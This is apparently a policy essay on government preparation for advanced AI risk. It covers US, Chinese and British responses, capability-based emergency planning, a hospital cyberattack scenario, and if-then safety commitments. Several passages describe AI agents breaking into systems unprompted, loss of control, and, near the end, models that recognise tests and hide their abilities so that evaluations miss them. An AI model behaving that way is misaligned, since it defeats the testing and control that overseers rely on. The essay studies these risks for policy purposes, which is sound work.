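The order doesn't change any company's duties, but it could make warnings harder to understand. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, while under the new usage "super intelligence" includes software that sorts tax forms. An official who reads that scientists fear superintelligence may think they fear the software the official already uses without trouble. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would also sound like a ban on all AI. No one has studied whether the new name confuses people, and agencies may well keep saying "AI" in conversation.

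Finally, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members as the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Clayton. Its job is to coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests.

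Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Formosa Deportiva's *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*. He also said that the group would examine existing law and consider what Congress might do, and he pointed to the risk models that banks have developed with their regulators. Bank regulators, however, can inspect and penalise banks, while the task force has no comparable power over AI developers.

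The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes plans to coordinate cases against foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can deter some people from misusing a model, but they usually act after a crime. The threat of prosecution does not deter an AI agent that breaks into a network without anyone's instructions, though it might make the company behind the agent more careful.

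### China's warnings and plans

Chinese officials sounded more worried about AI as Trump sounded less worried. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). According to the essay, leading models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post.

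The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster work on AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China had promised AI legislation before. The 2017 plan set 2025 as the date for initial AI laws, and the State Council put a draft AI law on its 2023 and 2024 legislative agendas. China has passed binding rules on particular uses of AI, including chatbots, but still has no comprehensive AI law.

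In October, China had also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists preventing misuse as one aim. The draft does not cover models that foreigners use through a website or app, or technology that is already public. It therefore does little to stop people abroad from misusing Chinese models and may do more to keep valuable methods from competitors.

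A government can publish an essay as easily as it can make any other statement, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. But officials also learn from party journals which opinions are safe to express. If Yudkowsky is right that embarrassment keeps people from raising the alarm, the essay may matter inside China even though it doesn't change any rules.

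### Help, improvisation or a race

| Advance | An early response | Delay | Later responses | Main character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | South Korean research fund | 2 days | Chinese national plan after 16 months | Promotion |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Temporary block in Italy | 4 months | US order and Bletchley summit after 11 months, EU agreement after 12 | Preparation |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Bans on the app | Under 3 weeks | US strategy after 6 months | Race, with some concern for privacy |
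| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Meeting with bank chiefs | Same day | US order after 8 weeks, clearinghouse after 14 | Preparation at first, then more of a race |

Governments responded to Mythos much faster than to ChatGPT, but their lasting measures were not stronger. Biden made reporting compulsory when ChatGPT had harmed few people, while the United States responded to Mythos with a voluntary review even though it could plainly break into real systems. The directive of 12 June was stricter than anything that followed ChatGPT, but it lasted only 18 days. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, especially as the American administration changed between them.

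People who think visibility worked can point to April. Banks heard about the danger the same day as the public, and large software companies had a head start on repairs. Governments also built something that should help with the next such model, and they did it before any catastrophic attack. American and British officials did not manage that with cheap drones. Gold Eagle and CISA's deadline are real preparation, and it is hard to imagine either coming so quickly if Anthropic had kept quiet.

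But this success depended on a company choosing to give the warning and delay a product. It also concerned hacking, the AI danger for which defenders are best prepared. If the company had instead announced a model that could design a biological virus, health ministries would have had no comparable list of faults to fix. Nobody has published a comparison of the flaws that organisations repaired with those that attackers later tried to use, which would be the best evidence for the hopeful view.

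Hendrix sees improvisation instead. Within a month, the White House dropped an order, signed a weaker one, and then acted against one company far more harshly than anything in either version. Allies had no warning, and developers could not tell what would get their next model switched off. In August, Senate Democrats called the government's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Lawfare refers readers to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's essay "AI Governance by Phone Call".

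Governments can act faster when they improvise. AI moves faster than legislatures, as shown by the growth in the length of tasks it can complete, and Commerce acted in days. If the hole in Fable 5's safeguards was as serious as officials feared, waiting for a finished procedure would have been foolish. Outsiders can't judge how serious it was, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic disputes the conclusion. The main weakness of acting case by case is that nobody can learn from a decision made this way, so the next official to face the same problem has to start again.

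It may also discourage companies from giving warnings. Anthropic publicly described how dangerous its model was, and two months later the government switched off that model's successors. Yann LeCun, formerly the head of AI research at Meta, thought the company had brought this on itself with its "fear mongering". Another developer that finds a comparable ability in its own model can announce it and risk losing weeks of sales, or keep quiet and hope that nobody notices. A legal duty to report would remove most of that choice. No company is known to have kept quiet for this reason, and in November Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in encryption, which suggests that the effect has not been large so far.

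Public statements are part of the case that Mythos fed a race. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Trump shelved the May order, citing the need to beat China, and in September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Axios reported that by the end of June China was getting closer to having its own model to match Mythos. When a company in one country announces that it has found flaws in every major operating system, it warns defenders but also shows rival intelligence services why they would want the same capability.

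After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American politicians came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. Satellite photographs had made it fairly clear by 1961 that the gap did not exist, but fear of it had already helped to speed up the American missile programme. A government can easily make the same mistake with AI if it infers a rival's strength from one impressive demonstration.

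Mythos can't have started the AI race, because the Trump administration had been talking about AI dominance since its first week, more than a year before the model appeared. In June the government also took an American company's best models off the market for 18 days, which seems inconsistent with trying to win a race.

Comparing the two versions of the June order gives a better idea of how rivalry affected the response. Lennett found them nearly identical. Both included the clearinghouse and the instruction to set tests for hacking ability. The only substantial cut he identified was to the time for government review, which fell to a third of what the government had first proposed. Repairing software makes a country stronger whether or not it has rivals, so critics of the May draft had little reason to oppose it, but review delays the country's own companies. Visible danger seems to have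 been enough to bring about measures that strengthen a country regardless of rivals, but not measures that slow its companies. This fits the pattern with armed drones and climate treaties.

This is only one comparison, and the companies' wish to avoid delay could explain the cut even if rivalry with China played no part. Trump gave that rivalry as his reason, but Musk and Zuckerberg run AI companies that the review would have slowed. A fairer test would be whether the government has used its 30 days since August, and whether it has ever asked a developer to wait longer. Those records would show how far the June order has led to actual preparation, but the White House has kept them private.

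## Whether governments must foresee a threat to prepare for it

The June order covers only models that are good at hacking, the danger officials had just seen. But some preparation can work against more than one danger. A hospital with a backup generator, for example, is ready for a power cut whether a storm or a saboteur causes it. If much of a government's preparation works the same way, governments need less warning about AI than hopeful writers, sceptics and people who fear complacency suppose, because all three groups assume that governments prepare for particular dangers they see coming.

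### How governments plan for emergencies now

British officials estimate how likely each national risk is and how much harm a "reasonable worst case" would do, but keep the full results secret. The UK government published the public version, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 95 risks and explains that officials look two years ahead for malicious threats and five for accidents and natural hazards.

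Much of the work of preparing for a crisis doesn't depend on predicting its cause, although one department has to plan for each risk. The UK government's update on its response to the Covid inquiry describes a general framework for any crisis and a separate internal plan for each catastrophic risk. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that officials assessed 23 response capabilities this year and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. They also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic rehearsal in British history. During storms in January 2026, the Cabinet Office sent emergency alerts to about 500,000 people, and it could also send them after a cyberattack.

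AI fits awkwardly into this system. The guide separates acute risks, which strike suddenly, from chronic risks, which do damage over many years, and it classes AI as chronic, along with climate change. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen acute events such as cyberattacks. In February a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include AI escaping human control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science department's own AI risk register already included it. But outsiders cannot easily tell who would take charge. A UK parliamentary committee found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which parts of national security.

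Britain began working out a response to rogue AI agents only after several had broken into real systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October 2026 the government asked three bodies, including the AI Security Institute, to develop ways to contain such incidents, and that many details were still undecided.

The United States has long planned from lists of capabilities. In the mid-2000s the Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 disaster scenarios and used them to list what agencies across the country should be able to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. CISA held two AI exercises with companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI-related security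 incidents, but companies don't have to take part. When officials decided in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, they improvised by using export law.

Chinese officials manage every emergency in four phases. They first try to prevent it and prepare for it, then watch for early signs, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to chatbots and similar services, and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

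On paper this is closer to an emergency plan for AI than anything Britain has published. But the guidelines aren't binding, and China's AI rules mostly deal with banned content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want the government to also require tests for catastrophic dangers, and they cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk tests. Chinese regulators can move quickly against smaller problems. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments, and central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned firms and government agencies over worries about data.

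### Planning without a forecast

Mengesha and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the highest expected harm. In an invented example, a flood that would cost £2 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of £100 million a year. An AI disaster that would cost £1 trillion has an expected cost of £10 million a year if its annual chance is 1 in 100,000, and £10 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Experts' forecasts about AI differ by factors of ten or more, so a ranking could put AI far below floods or far above them.

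The alternative is *capability-based planning*, in which a government builds general abilities to respond instead of plans for specific predicted threats. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on AI in four steps:

1. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological attack and cyberattack.
2. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions have eight combinations of answers, and they looked for a scenario to fit each.
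3. They listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off access to a model that is already in use.
4. They judged each capability against each scenario. They asked whether it would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness (*E*) and its harmful side effects (*X*) from 1 to 3.

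A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is

*R* = the number of scenarios in which it is needed, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2.

No probabilities enter the calculation. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely and someone who thinks it absurd can use the same table.

Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified in 32%, the most of any capability. Governments could improvise much less for loss of control than for cyberattacks, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

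The team rated only 13 capabilities because it ran out of time for the other 52. The researchers did the rating themselves, at most twice for each capability, and call the ranking tentative. Their method also requires some foresight, because somebody has to think of the scenarios, and all four kinds of crisis were already familiar from writing about AI risk. Leaving out probabilities isn't neutral either, because it gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one. The American planners who wrote 12 terrorism scenarios had the same problem. Listing what might happen is much easier than forecasting what will, but the list can still miss something.

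Like the health security index of 2019, a list of capabilities may also say little about how a government will perform.

### Seventy-two hours after an attack on hospitals

Suppose that an AI agent disables the computers of several dozen hospitals overnight. The table lists what a government would need in the first three days, and whether preparing each item requires planners to expect that AI could be the cause.

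| Needed within 72 hours | Must planners have expected AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals that can take ambulances and urgent patients | No | Any long computer failure creates this need |
| Paper records, and staff who have practised with them | No | Same |
| Extra blood that suits most patients, and working laboratories elsewhere | No | Same |
| Clean backups, and engineers to restore them | No | Any destructive attack creates this need |
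| One organisation in charge | No | Every national emergency needs one |
| Alerts and advice for the public | No | Same |
| Repairs to the same flaw in other hospitals | Partly | An AI agent may find new flaws as fast as staff fix old ones |
| Investigators who can recognise an AI agent at work | Yes | They need unusual skills and records |
| Someone at each AI developer who can search its logs and block an account at night | Yes | Governments have to arrange this beforehand |
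| Legal power and technical means to stop the computers running the agent | Yes | A new law may take months |

Most items on the list would be the same whether an AI or a person had written the virus. Several take years to prepare, so a government can need a long time to get ready even though it doesn't need a forecast about AI.

Past attacks on British hospitals suggest that governments can prepare for a threat without foreseeing the technology behind it. In 2017 the WannaCry virus disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan but had never tested it locally, and at first nobody was sure who should lead. Predicting the technology would not have fixed either problem. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that tested blood for London hospitals. Doctors could no longer match blood to patients at the usual speed, so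 the health service appealed for donors with type O blood, which most people can receive in an emergency.

A general plan could still fail if AI increases the scale of an attack. A hospital whose computers are down can send patients to the next hospital only if that hospital's computers are running. Planners can prepare for this without knowing that AI will be the cause, but they do have to imagine an attack on many hospitals at once, and AI makes such an attack more likely.

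The three items that do depend on expecting AI may decide how long the attack lasts, and Britain seems least ready on these. OpenAI's warning to Australia about its Medicare system went to an inbox for tips from the public, as can happen when nobody has arranged a contact. Britain is considering a duty to report serious AI incidents, but Polo told ITPro that it might apply only to victims, such as hospitals, and not to AI companies.

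Ministers may also lack the power to stop an agent. An amendment backed by 11 MPs would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency and make their operators hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government rejected the idea in September 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026)). That is a good objection if the agent is running abroad, but not if it is running in a British data centre.

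Governments can prepare for AI attacks without knowing which model will attack or when. They only need to know that a model could attack, and several already have. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the government is exploring changes to a cyber security bill to better protect hospitals from AI.

### Options that expire

A government that becomes worried late can still buy generators, but it may no longer be able to restrain AI development, so Barnett wants some decisions made early. He describes 15 ways governments could lose that ability and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

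Inspectors would have to monitor smaller groups of chips as training came to need fewer of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that Barnett helped to write, would let people keep up to 16 advanced AI chips without monitoring, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. As a rough calculation, if developers need 10,000 chips to train a model today and the requirement falls threefold a year, 16 chips will be enough in almost six years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they will be enough in about 19 months. After that, inspectors would have to watch every small group of chips in the world. The calculation assumes that chips don't improve and that training takes as long as it does now. The estimates of progress are so far apart that a government can't use it to work out how much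 time is left.

Barnett doesn't ask officials to predict a catastrophe, only to preserve the choice. That is worth doing if

*C* < *q* × *V*,

where *C* is the cost of keeping the option, *q* is the chance that the government will later want to use it, and *V* is what it would then be worth. If the option costs £1 billion and would be worth £1 trillion, *q* needs to be only 1 in 1,000. A forecast has crept back in, but a very undemanding one.

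Barnett's proposals may have greater drawbacks than he suggests. He wants chips to report their location and fewer direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies, strengthening companies that are already very powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that some measures work only if governments start early, but it recommends spreading data centres and key parts of chip production across democratic countries, so that nobody can use AI to seize power. Barnett wants chip-making to stay concentrated so that inspectors can keep count of the chips. Locating production in a few friendly countries could perhaps satisfy both aims, but beyond that, officials have to judge whether losing control of AI or a seizure of power is the greater danger.

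Officials can't make that choice from a general plan. Such a plan also wouldn't have given Britain radar, which officials developed because they knew that bombers were the threat. Foresight seems to matter more for preventing a disaster than for coping with one. It matters most for loss of control, where coping may be impossible.

### Rules agreed in advance

If-then rules could make governments less dependent on foresight and on somebody becoming alarmed at the right moment. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called them "if-then commitments". A complete rule names a capability, a test for it, a response, and someone who must carry out the response. People who disagree about when a model will be able to help make a biological weapon may still agree on what should happen if one can. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which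 OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote, likewise argues that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

Such rules also save time. Suppose the danger begins when models can manage 170-hour tasks, and task length doubles every four to seven months. A legislature that needs nine months to act would have to start when models could manage tasks of 36 to 70 hours. If a rule already existed, and testing and response together took three months, officials could wait until models managed tasks of about 100 to 126 hours. The evidence would be clearer by then, and a wrong guess about the rate of progress would do less harm.

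Developers already have many such rules. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections for a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping to make weapons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. But the developer largely decides what goes in the framework, and its thresholds bind only the developer. Neither law specifies what a government must do when a model passes a threshold.

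Companies usually test their own models, and they lose money if a model passes a capability threshold. Their thresholds also differ so much that outsiders can't easily compare them, and government testers depend on access that companies can withdraw. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting computing power, which is easier to measure than ability. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many, so the ban would cover models much weaker than today's best. As algorithms improved, the limit would also allow more capable models.

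A safety rule does little if companies can drop it when following it becomes expensive. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop a model at all. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them never published the safety framework they had promised. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because competitors might not stop. Making such a rule law helps only if companies would lose more by breaking it than by following it. The maximum fine is $1 million under California's SB 53 and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, both small compared with the revenue a frontier model can bring in.

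Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their if-then plans. Officials could then spot conflicts between plans, such as a hospital relying on a cloud company to cut off an attacker when the cloud company plans to wait for a government order. Companies might also put down a deposit that they would lose if they failed to act. Some power to waive a rule is still sensible, because a test can give a false alarm. The decision should probably belong to someone who doesn't profit from the model, and they should have to explain it publicly.

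Nothing happens if a model passes the threshold and nobody notices. If two independent tests each detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if the model recognises tests and hides what it can do, both may fail for the same reason, and the second adds almost nothing. Models could also change too much between tests. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over all AI research, and within about 18 months a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. A developer that tested every three months would then miss about two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, between tests.

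By the time someone found out, the dangerous model would already exist. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, as Anthropic did in 2025, and apply the safeguards unless testers can show a model is below the threshold. The rule would trigger too often, and companies would complain, sometimes rightly, that they were paying for safeguards against dangers that didn't exist. A government would have to decide in advance how many false alarms to accept.
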